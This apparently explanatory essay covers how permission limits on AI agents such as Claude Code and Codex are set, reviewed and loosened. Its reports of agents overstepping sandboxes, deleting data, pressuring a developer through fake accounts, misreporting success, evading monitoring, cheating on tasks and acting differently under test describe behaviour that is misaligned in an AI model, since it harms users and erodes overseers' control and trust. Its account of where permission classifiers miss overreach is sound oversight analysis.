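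Defenders reply that the system can send a blocked action to a person for approval instead of abandoning it. In Kolluri and colleagues' tests with GPT-5, the basic agent needed about 52 approvals over the tasks it completed, while Prudentia needed about 7. Prudentia needed fewer partly because it can ask the user once whether to trust an email containing ten jobs, instead of asking for approval of each job. But if the user answers carelessly, the mistake applies to all ten jobs.

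Asking people for permission less often should make them less likely to answer carelessly. Some companies replace these people with a permission classifier, which can consider context but brings back the uncertainty that fixed code was meant to remove.

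## 2025 to 2026: How coding agents were given more authority

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally needed the user's approval before it edited a file or ran a command. Since August 2026, new sessions on most plans have started in a different mode, in which code approves routine edits and a second model approves or blocks riskier actions. Anthropic has published detailed figures about the change, some of them unfavorable to the product.

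### Users who stopped approving each action

Users could already turn the prompts off, and many did so long before the default changed. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. Among people who had reached 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experience may have made people more trusting, or those who stay for 750 sessions may have been more relaxed about approvals from the start.

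Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for newer users. (A turn is the agent's work from a user's message until it stops.) Anthropic thinks this shows that people move from approving each step to stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but someone who approves every action has little need to interrupt, so the rate could rise even if experienced users were watching less closely.

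The typical turn stayed at about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. It did not jump when new models came out, which suggests that trust and more ambitious projects drove the rise as well as capability. Users may also take weeks to discover what a new model can do, which would make the rise more gradual. The 99.9th percentile fell somewhat after mid-January, as the number of users doubled.

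Greater capability clearly played some part. Inside Anthropic, the agent's success rate on employees' hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Anthropic concluded that models could handle more autonomy than people were giving them. It cited tests by the research organisation METR, which estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had an even chance of completing tasks that take a person nearly five hours. But those tests have no real consequences, so they measure whether a model can finish a task, not how much damage it might do along the way.

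The study also covered agents that other companies build on Anthropic's models, where people had some involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex. Approving every step becomes less practical as tasks get longer, so people may supervise least closely where mistakes are hardest to spot.

### The permission classifier

In March 2026 Anthropic introduced auto mode, a middle option between constant permission prompts and none at all. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the kind of incident auto mode was meant to prevent. One agent misread an instruction and deleted branches (separate lines of work on a program) from a shared server. Another uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster. Both agents were working toward the user's goal but did more than the user intended.

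Auto mode sorts actions into three tiers:

1. Code allows tools that can't change anything, such as file searches, along with commands that the user has already permitted by a narrow rule.
2. Code allows edits to files in the project folder, because the user can review them later.
3. A permission classifier judges everything else, including most shell commands, web requests and changes to files elsewhere.

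The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a yes-or-no answer and is instructed to block when in doubt. If it would block the action, the second reviews the same information and reasons step by step before deciding. Most actions pass the first stage, which keeps computing costs down.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results of those actions. The agent therefore can't persuade it to approve an action, and instructions hidden in a web page can't reach it directly. A separate check scans incoming pages and files for hidden instructions and warns the agent about them.

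Leaving out the results also removes facts the classifier could use. If the agent cancels a job called "abc123", the classifier can't determine whether the agent found that name in a list or invented it. Anthropic tried including the missing text, but the classifier then did worse on cases of overreach. A version that received only the agent's actions missed the fewest dangerous ones, but it also blocked actions that users had clearly requested.

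After a block, the agent gets the reason and an instruction to find a safer way to continue. The program stops and asks the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. Ordinary code counts the blocks, and users can't change either limit.

### Ten dangerous actions in 10,000

Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 actions from its employees' ordinary work, 52 real actions in which an agent had overreached, and 1,000 invented attempts to leak data.

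| | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real overreaching actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| Invented data leaks missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, of which 10 are dangerous (an assumed figure, not a measured one). With both stages, the classifier blocks about 8 of the dangerous actions and misses about 2. It also blocks about 40 of the 9,990 harmless ones, or one in 250, so roughly five out of six blocks are false alarms.

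The first stage alone would block about 850 harmless actions and miss 0.7 dangerous ones on average. Adding the second stage prevents about 810 of those false alarms but raises the average number of missed dangerous actions to 1.7. This is worthwhile if the additional missed action deletes a temporary file, but not if it deletes a customer database.

The number of dangerous actions that get through also depends on how much the agent does. If a better model halves the share of dangerous actions, but people let it take ten times as many actions, the expected number of misses rises from 1.7 to 8.5. Similarly, the cap on each refund did not limit the total amount refunded.

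The 17% is uncertain because it comes from only 52 cases, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed change has not asked it to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions, but found no wording whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

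In March, Anthropic presented auto mode as a large improvement for people who had switched off all the checks, but "arguably a regression" for people who carefully approved every action. Five months later, it made auto mode the default for people who still used the approval prompts.

### Why Anthropic changed the default

The argument for the change was that most people do not review actions carefully. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of permission prompts, compared with the 93% Anthropic had reported in March. They rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented for approval.

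A high approval rate alone is weak evidence of carelessness. If one action in a thousand is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9% of all actions. The contrast with plans is more informative, although a plan also gives people more to disagree with. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which used a model to analyse about 400,000 sessions, estimated that people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. Permission prompts usually concern decisions about how to do the work.

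The rules users wrote for themselves are better evidence that the approval prompts were failing. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had created a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Anthropic counted 5% who allowed every command, and another 43% with rules such as one that allows anything starting with "python". Such a rule is almost as broad as allowing every command, because a Python program can delete files or send them to a stranger. The share of users with such rules was growing by about one percentage point a week. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts switched off.

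This is a case of authority creep. Each rule saves a few clicks, nobody reviews the whole list, and the prompts that still appear make the user feel in control. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of 290 reports of agents damaging files, found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of the incidents. In 80 of those 105, actions ran with automatic approval. In 31, some of which are also among the 80, the prompt did not make the command's effect clear. For instance, a request to run a set-up script looks routine, but approving it approves everything in the script.

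To compare people with the classifier directly, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The dangerous command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 (89%). The testers refused only 6 of the commands that auto mode allowed, so requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands and let 110 through.

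Testers also refused fewer of the dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early in the session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. In the 1996 monitoring experiment, people paid better attention after doing the task by hand for ten minutes, but answering prompts apparently doesn't give people that practice.

Auto mode became the default on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans on 14 August (Hall, 2026, *PSA*, 9to5Mac). Later versions of Claude Code made it the default for interactive sessions on nearly all other plans. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that most of its other Claude apps would follow the next week.

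### How far the evidence goes

Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result, since it also reported that business customers who used auto mode completed about 25% more proposed code changes. That doesn't make the tester experiment wrong, but the set-up probably favoured the classifier. The testers might have read more carefully if their own files had been at risk. The planted command was also unrelated to the task, so a classifier that compares actions with the user's request could catch it more easily than real overreach, which usually resembles something the user asked for.

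An independent experiment, reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), gave a less one-sided result. In it, 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated agent through a day of 18 everyday actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. One group approved each action, another relied on a model to review them, and a third wrote rules in advance.

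Yan's figures imply that people who reviewed each action blocked about 60% of the overreaching ones, while review by a model blocked about 54%. The group that set rules blocked about 40%. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each kind of action, and they chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. So they still had to make most of the decisions during the day, and they usually approved.

People probably did so much better here than in Anthropic's experiment because they had just practised on eight examples and had only 18 actions to consider. Anthropic estimates that developers using Claude Code have to make dozens or hundreds of decisions a day in response to its prompts. The two experiments suggest that people can review actions fairly well for a short time but end up doing it badly if they have to continue for long, which agrees with the vigilance research that Bainbridge cited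 in 1983. They don't show how well a person would do with only five important actions to review a day.

Professional developers also report approving actions without much attention. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Developers who gave their agents more autonomy did this more often. So did those who knew of security incidents or worrying practices, perhaps because heavy users hear about more of them. The survey relied on self-reports from an unrepresentative sample, but Anthropic had no part in it.

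Anthropic's evidence from real use is harder to interpret. The company had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Of the manually approved sessions, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But flagged sessions are not a random sample, and the announcement doesn't give the share of sessions flagged in each mode. If the safety systems flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions, the same figures would imply serious harm in 0.063% of all manual sessions and 0.072% of all auto mode sessions, which would make auto mode look slightly worse. Users also chose their own mode, and those who chose auto mode may do different work.

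Two outside organisations tested resistance to attack. Apollo Research, an AI safety company in Britain, inserted attacks into records of real coding sessions and shared some of them with Anthropic, which used them to improve the classifier. The miss rate across all the attacks fell from 12% to 7%. The new version also caught about half of the unshared attacks that the old version had missed, so the improvement did not come only from memorising the shared ones.

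Trajectory Labs tried 72 scenarios with hidden instructions, ten times each. No attack succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. However, only 0.09% succeeded on average against Anthropic's latest models with the checks off, so this result is mostly due to the models and very little to the classifier. A model that resists hidden instructions can still overreach on its own initiative, which is the problem the classifier was mainly built to address.

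All the published figures concern Claude Code. Many users of other Claude apps aren't programmers and have no version history from which to restore a deleted file. Yan's participants resemble these users more closely than Anthropic's testers do, and in Yan's experiment, review by a model did no better than review by people.

### Exactly what moved

Anthropic's current documentation gives a fixed order in which Claude Code checks each action. The table shows who decides in some common cases.

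| Action | Manual mode | Auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| Searching files in the project | Code allows it | Code allows it |
| Editing an ordinary project file | A person | Code allows it |
| A command that fits a narrow allow rule | Code allows it | Code allows it |
| A command that fits a broad allow rule | Code allows it | The classifier |
| Most other commands that can change something | A person | The classifier |
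| A command that fits a deny rule | Code blocks it | Code blocks it |
| A recognised command to delete the home directory | A person | A person, or code blocks it if nobody answers |

Most of the authority that moved went from people to a model, but the agent did not always gain authority. Auto mode suspends broad allow rules, such as the one for "python", until the user leaves the mode, so commands that those rules let run unchecked are now checked. Users who read every prompt have had their own careful review replaced by that of a fallible model. Anthropic's case for the default depends on users who wrote broad allow rules far outnumbering those who read every prompt.

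The classifier's rules have also changed since March, when there were more than 20 default rules for blocking actions. The documentation now lists more than 40 kinds of blocked action, but one restriction has been loosened. In March the default rules stopped an agent from sending changes directly to a project's main branch, the version that everyone else builds on. Auto mode now allows this by default in the repository where the agent is working, although the classifier still checks the changes for secrets and other dangers. Users who kept the default settings therefore gave their agents this permission when they updated the software.

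Code also does not fully protect the settings that define the agent's permissions. In auto mode, the classifier, which is itself a model, reviews the agent's attempts to change most of its configuration files. By default, the classifier is told to block an agent from changing its own permissions. Users who want a firmer barrier can turn on a setting that makes Claude Code's file-editing tools refuse to write to settings files in every mode.

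### "Hard denies"

In August, Anthropic described sending code or secrets to outsiders as a "hard deny", a category of action that the classifier is designed never to approve. Despite their name, hard denies are written descriptions that the classifier "reads as natural-language rules", according to Anthropic's documentation on configuring auto mode.

Within the classifier, a hard deny is stronger than other rules. Users can override a "soft deny", which covers actions such as overwriting a project's history, by asking for that exact action, but they can't override a hard deny this way. The classifier still has to recognise that an action falls into the hard-deny category, and it missed 5.7% of the invented data leaks in the March tests. Companies can also replace the default list, and a company that adds its own rule without including a particular keyword discards the built-in rule against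 leaks.

*Ajar* (2026), an outside study of auto mode in Claude Code, shows how much weight the classifier gives to the user's words. The researchers normally used the agent's background instructions to make it propose an action, then recorded whether auto mode blocked the action. When they put the same instruction in the user's message, auto mode allowed every action they tried. Anthropic largely intended this, since the classifier's job is to keep the agent within the user's wishes, but the classifier offers much less protection when the user asks for something unwise.

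A limit that the user states in conversation, such as "don't deploy until I've checked", is weaker still. The classifier looks for it in the conversation each time, so the limit can disappear when the software shortens an old conversation. For a firm guarantee, the documentation recommends a deny rule, which code applies before the classifier receives the action. Administrators can set company-wide deny rules that employees can't override.

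Deny rules are narrow, however, because they reliably block only commands whose text matches a pattern. According to the documentation, a rule for commands beginning with "git push" does not match the same command with an extra option between the two words. The classifier would probably recognise both versions, since it can identify a dangerous action in many forms, but it sometimes makes mistakes. A sandbox avoids both problems for some risks because it restricts what a command can reach, however the agent writes it.

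### Codex and its sandbox

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, runs in a sandbox by default. It can edit files and run commands in a set folder but has no network access, and it needs approval to go further. In April 2026, OpenAI released a feature that sends requests for approval to a second agent instead of a person (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026, *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*).

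One illustration covers 10,000 Codex actions inside OpenAI. 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and needed no review. The other 720 would have prompted a person for approval, but went to the reviewer instead, which approved 713 and refused 7. After the refusals, Codex found a safer way to continue in 4 cases and stopped to ask the user in 3. The reviewer's approval rate, about 99%, was even higher than that of Claude Code's users, which is another reason not to treat a high approval rate as proof of inattention.

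OpenAI had seen the same problems with manual approval. A sizable minority of its staff who used Codex had allowed every command starting with "python". One person had permanently allowed Codex to start another copy of itself with all checks turned off.

In tests with invented cases, the reviewer caught 90.3% of overreaching actions. This isn't comparable with the 83% that Anthropic's classifier caught in March, because Anthropic's cases were real. Trębacz and colleagues found that more powerful models were better at recognising risks and the user's intentions, so this kind of check should improve as models do. But they don't expect it to provide firm guarantees, and write that it "sacrifices determinism for expressivity" compared with traditional security.

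The two reviewers work from different information. According to OpenAI's documentation for the feature, *Auto-review*, its reviewer receives the results of the agent's actions and some of its messages, and can look up missing facts. It could therefore check where the name of a job came from, which Anthropic's classifier cannot do. But it also reads text that an attacker may have written. In Trajectory Labs' test, 5.83% of attacks succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with automatic review, compared with 19.03% when it had full access. However, Anthropic paid for the test, and OpenAI had updated the feature by the time Anthropic published the results.

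OpenAI calls automatic review "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant". The sandbox's boundaries stay the same, and the only change is who rules on exceptions. The user remains the default reviewer, according to OpenAI's documentation. If too many harmless requests reach the reviewer, OpenAI advises developers to adjust the sandbox instead of training the reviewer to approve them. Claude Code users can also combine auto mode with a sandbox, but Codex's design makes the sandbox the starting point.

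Changing the reviewer has some of the same effect as granting permission, because the safety of a boundary with exceptions depends on who grants them, just as the safety of MCAS depended on pilots' reactions. When a person reviewed the requests, no model could take Codex outside the sandbox without human approval. With automatic review, one model can request an exception and another can approve it. The sandbox is still a hard limit on actions the reviewer refuses, but not on those it approves.

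When OpenAI's own staff use Codex, the reviewer doesn't control every limit. OpenAI requires everyone to run the agent in a sandbox, and its network policy blocks certain destinations and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. The refund shop could similarly keep the $500 cap as the point where review begins, let a second model decide on larger refunds, and have the payment tool reject anything above $5,000 even if both models approve it.

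## 2026: Whether stronger models respect limits, and rules for changing them

A payment tool that rejects every refund above $5,000 works whatever the models output, as long as its code has no gaps. But code often has gaps. An engineer might leave a password in a file that the agent can read, or forget that the agent can also issue gift cards. It then matters whether a model that finds a gap will use it, and whether stronger models are more or less likely to.

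### A sandbox with a hole in it

Anthropic tests whether its models respect limits by giving them routine tasks in sandboxes it has deliberately weakened, with something useful just outside. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that Claude Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios. The rate was 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 3.1% for Claude Mythos 5.2, which came out in November 2026 and shares its underlying model with Fable 5.2.

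These figures cover only cases in which a model used what it found. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O’Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes what appears to be the same test and also reports how often a model reaches outside the sandbox at all. Recent Claude models still did this in a fifth to a third of cases, so a company that needs its agent to stay inside shouldn't treat 3.1% as the rate at which it reaches outside.

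The newer model is also better at finding gaps. On an Anthropic benchmark of 1,829 published software vulnerabilities, Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% and Opus 5.5 rediscovered 81.3%. METR (2026), which evaluated Mythos 5.2 before its release, considered it substantially better than Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results.

The chance that an agent misuses a gap is the chance that it finds one multiplied by the chance that it then uses it. The chance of use fell by a factor of about 13 between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.2. If Mythos 5 could find a way out of 1% of ordinary sandboxes and Mythos 5.2 could do so for 13% (both figures are invented), the overall risk would be about 0.4% for both models, because the improvement in behaviour would only have offset the improvement in skill.

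### Cheating on ordinary tasks

The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one scenario, an agent assigned to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, and didn't report the deletion.

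The table gives the rates for eight of the 20 models. The figures for the Claude models, Grok and Gemini 3.8 Flash also appear in a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
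| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Stronger models do not always respect limits better. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic, which make some of the strongest, took the seven best places, but the stronger Fable 5.2 cheated exactly as often as Opus 5.5. Earlier generations sometimes got worse as they got stronger. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) recounts a 2025 experiment by Palisade Research in which models had to beat a chess program they could not beat fairly. OpenAI's o1-preview tried to hack the game in 36% of its runs, and the newer o3 hacked it in 88%.

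Mythos 5 was also a step back in respecting limits. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave it a cybersecurity exercise with internet access and without the usual safeguards. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs. In one case it used fake accounts to pressure a real developer to approve malicious code.

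Training aimed at the behaviour probably explains these rises and falls better than capability does. After that incident and others, Anthropic identified motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task as two faults in its models, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). If later models have low rates because of work on such faults, a developer that neglected that work could see the rates rise again in its next model, however capable.

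A model that cheats on small tasks may also misbehave in worse ways. InternetUA mentions Anthropic research from August 2026 in which models that had learned to cheat during training went on to more serious misbehaviour.

### When a model suspects a test

A model may behave differently when it thinks somebody is testing it. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reviews Anthropic's published figures for Mythos 5.2. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal state reviewed each transcript, and a judge scored whether the model treated the situation as a test and let that shape a real choice. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or higher out of 10 in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

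It is even more common for a model to merely suspect that it is being tested. In a test that AISI described in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

None of these figures measures how the suspicion affects the model's behaviour. cheema mainly complains that Anthropic estimates neither the direction nor the size of the effect, and the direction isn't obvious. A model that behaves well because it thinks it is being watched will behave worse in real use, but a model that believes nothing around it is real may take less care during the test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' computer systems. In the exercise, Claude was told that it was in a simulation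 without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the real internet.

Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models did better than Mythos 5 because of improved training or because they knew they were being evaluated, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). If the models knew, their good test results are a poor reason to loosen a limit. Bad results are more informative, because a model that breaks rules when it suspects it is being watched is unlikely to be more careful when it doesn't, unless it thought the whole situation was a game.

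Records of real work avoid much of this problem. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) studied 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. In about 2% of them, an agent seriously misrepresented its success, and severe evasion of monitoring was about as common. Some agents merged changes into a project's main version without authorisation or falsely claimed that a reviewing agent had approved their work.

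### How many clean trials a looser limit needs

Suppose that a company watches an agent make *n* decisions and finds no failures. If the agent fails with probability *p* each time, independently, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* that would make this chance 5%. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and that of 1 − *p* is about −*p* when *p* is small, the bound is about

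3/*n*.

Mawer (2026), in *Do AI Coding Agents Cheat on Tests?*, ran Claude Code 200 times on a project that contained an approved cheat, and the agent never copied it. This result is still compatible with a failure rate of up to 1.5%. A company would need 30,000 clean trials to lower that bound to 1 in 10,000.

In the earlier refund shop example, a review cost $10 and the sensible cap was $10 divided by the error rate. If the shop uses the upper bound as its error rate, the number of clean trials a cap requires is three times the cap divided by $10.

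| Largest refund without review | Highest acceptable error rate | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|---|
| $500 | 2% | 150 |
| $2,000 | 0.5% | 600 |
| $5,000 | 0.2% | 1,500 |
| $100,000 | 0.01% | 30,000 |

A model must fail much less often than the bound allows to have a fair chance of passing. A model with a failure rate of exactly 1 in 10,000 has only a 5% chance of completing 30,000 trials without a failure. For an even chance, its failure rate must be about 1 in 43,000. A single failure in the 30,000 trials raises the bound to about 1.6 in 10,000, and the company must then extend the test to around 47,000 trials, with no second failure, to bring the bound back down to 1 in 10,000.

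The calculation also assumes that the company notices every failure. Anthropic's permission classifier caught 83% of real overreach in March. If the company catches failures at that rate, the number of trials rises from 30,000 to about 36,000. Anthropic's own search for incidents shows how easily one can be missed. Its first scan, of about 141,000 transcripts, found three of the four cases in which Claude had entered outside systems. The company found the fourth only in August, in a set of transcripts the first scan had missed. A later scan of about 481 million transcripts found no others as serious.

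Independent trials are harder to get when agents work together. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. Among agents who saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated too. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Mawer's agents did not copy the planted cheat, so the effect depends on the set-up, but a company can't assume it is absent. In an extreme case, 30,000 trials might come from 300 teams of 100 agents, with each team either all cheating or all behaving. The company would then have only 300 independent trials, and the bound would be 1%.

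A model's suspicion that it is being tested has a similar effect. If the model recognises 43% of the trials as tests and behaves well for that reason, only the other 17,100 count, and the bound is about 1.8 in 10,000. If it recognises 96%, only 1,200 count, and the bound is 1 in 400.

The trials must also resemble the decisions that the looser limit would allow. Thirty thousand problem-free refunds under a $500 cap are weak evidence of how the model would handle a $4,000 claim. Even if the shop records what the model recommends on large claims, the model may act differently when the payment is real.

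### Whether a new model starts from zero

Strictly speaking, the count restarts with every new model, because the old trials measured a different failure rate. Some counts therefore can't be finished before the next model is released. At 500 refunds a day, 30,000 trials take 60 days, but at 20 a day they take more than four years. Anthropic released Fable 5, Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2 within 2026.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, cites experience with earlier models as one reason to think that the company's current models are unlikely to be severely misaligned without anyone knowing. That seems reasonable where the company has used similar data and methods. But the report also lists among its limitations that a model's capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale, and that awareness of testing might be more common than the company believes.

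The sandbox results suggest giving old trials little weight. The rate of misuse changed by a factor of 12 between Mythos 5 and Opus 5.5, two models from the same developer. In the chess experiment, the rate more than doubled between two OpenAI models. A shop might count each old trial as a tenth of a new one, so that 30,000 clean trials with the old model would count as 3,000 and leave 27,000 to do with its replacement. The tenth is a guess, and a shop that had seen several upgrades could base the weight on how much the error rate changed each time.

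A shop could save time by running the new model on old claims with known correct outcomes. Thirty thousand claims might take a day instead of years. This would test the model's judgement well, but not how it responds to customers who adapt to it.

Changes to the harness can matter as much as a new model. O'Rahilly and Kaviani found that simple measures, such as describing the sandbox and its rules to the model, made models reach outside it up to 96% less often. If an engineer later deletes that description to shorten the instructions, the results of earlier trials no longer apply to the system in use, even though the model is the same.

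### Anthropic's constitution

Several organisations have written down how limits on an AI should change, or who should decide. Anthropic publishes a constitution, a long document on how Claude should think and act, and uses it in training. The January 2026 version lists seven "hard constraints", such as never helping to create biological weapons, that no instruction or argument can lift. Anthropic leaves almost everything else to Claude's judgement, because rules can fail in situations nobody foresaw. It also promises in the document to "aim to give Claude more autonomy as trust increases".

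Despite their name, the hard constraints depend on training rather than on code outside the model, so they are not hard limits like the $5,000 block. The constitution also says Claude should behave the same whether or not it suspects a test, and calls it "prudent to behave as if the consequences may be real". If training fully achieved this, test results would be much better evidence for granting the autonomy promised in the constitution.

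The best objection to giving Claude more autonomy "as trust increases" is that the constitution sets no failure rate or number of trials that would earn it. Anthropic makes the decision, and it gains business when Claude can do more. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026), who blogs as thezvi, makes a similar complaint about the company's tests for biological risk. Mowshowitz agrees with the decision not to move Mythos 5.2 into a stricter category, but asks what higher number would have changed it. Anthropic could reply that a single number would miss a lot of what its staff learn about a model, but it could still publish a number below which it would never loosen a limit.

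### Microsoft's draft code

In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its own models. As THE Journal reported in *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026), the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. It requires models to accept shutdown and to fail a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, but it intends a revised version to guide development from 2027.

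Under this ranking, a model doesn't gain authority by becoming more capable. People may still decide to loosen a limit, since that is also human control. The draft's ranking therefore determines whether a rule or a task takes priority when they conflict, but not how strict the rule should be. The ranking also fits well with limits in code, because an agent that accepts failure has no reason to look for another way to pay an $800 refund.

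The most serious objection to putting human control first is that it depends on the judgment of the people who exercise it. Anthropic's testers refused fewer than one in seven of the dangerous commands they saw. A code that ranks their approval above the model's own caution could make some outcomes worse, unless the model is also allowed to refuse. Failing a task can also cause harm. For example, an agent that stops halfway through moving a shop's records to a new system may leave staff unable to use either the old records or the new ones.

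### Change control plans for medical AI

The US Food and Drug Administration has a more exact procedure for changing medical devices, including AI software. A company that sells AI software for reading scans will want to retrain it as new data arrive, but a significant change to a device normally requires a new application. A law passed in 2022 lets the company include a plan for future changes in its application for the device. It then needs no new application for changes "consistent with a predetermined change control plan" that the agency has approved.

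The agency's guidance, which it finalised in December 2024, asks for three things in a plan:

1. A description of modifications, which lists the changes the company intends to make.
2. A modification protocol, which sets out how the company will develop and test each change and what results it must achieve.
3. An impact assessment, which weighs the benefits and risks of the changes.

For example, a plan for software that detects strokes might let the company release a version retrained for a new type of scanner if it still finds at least 92% of the strokes in a reserved set of scans. The plan would not cover a change that gives the software a new intended use, such as detecting tumours.

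The refund shop could write a similar plan for its cap. The cap might start at $500 and rise to $2,000 after 600 audited trials without a wrong approval. It would return to $500 after any serious error or when the supplier installs a new model.

Writing the plan in advance prevents a subtle form of cheating, in which the shop repeats the test until the model passes. A model with an error rate of 0.5% has about a 5% chance of completing 600 trials without an error. If an impatient manager restarts the count after every error and makes ten attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds rises to about 40%. A plan can limit the number of attempts or require more trials after each failure.

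The main weakness of such plans is that they cover only foreseen changes. Retraining a stroke detector is a narrow change with a clear test, but when a shop's supplier replaces a general-purpose model, the new one may be able to write programs or persuade customers in ways the plan's tests don't measure. A plan can deal with this by treating every new model as outside its terms, but then it saves little work for a company whose models change every few months.

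### Fixed, revised or tightening limits

A company can keep a limit fixed, revise it on evidence, or tighten it as models grow more capable. Keeping it fixed makes sense when the limit depends on something other than the model's behaviour. The shop must keep $20,000 for wages however many clean refunds its agent has made. But a fixed limit can go out of date without anyone noticing. If the shop hires more staff, $20,000 will no longer cover the wages, and nobody could tell that from the agent's clean record.

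If a limit exists because the model makes mistakes, it makes sense to revise it based on evidence. Evidence can justify either tightening or loosening the limit, but tightening requires far less of it. If a model's failure rate were 1 in 10,000, there would be only about a 1% chance of seeing any failure in the first 100 trials, so a single early failure is a good reason to tighten a limit that assumed such a low rate.

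AISI restricted its testing and then eased the restriction within two months. In August 2026 it reported the incident with Mythos 5 and paused its riskiest cybersecurity tests. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how AISI then tightened controls on internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran, and reconsidered their design. By 1 October it could resume most of its testing. The evidence for resuming was mostly about the new controls rather than the models, which avoids the difficulty of counting 30,000 clean trials.

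The third policy treats capability as a reason for stricter limits, even if the model has done nothing wrong. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 says the company restricted access to some biology research because Mythos 5.1 was so capable in that area, although the company judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for helping to develop new biological weapons. The main danger comes from people who misuse the model, so good behavior with honest users would be weak evidence for removing the restriction.

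A similar argument applies to an agent's access to its own settings. A weak model might not understand the file that contains its spending cap, but a strong one could find the file and change the cap. Economic models of delegation support this, because in them the right amount of discretion depends on the agent's ability and also on how far its aims differ from its principal's.

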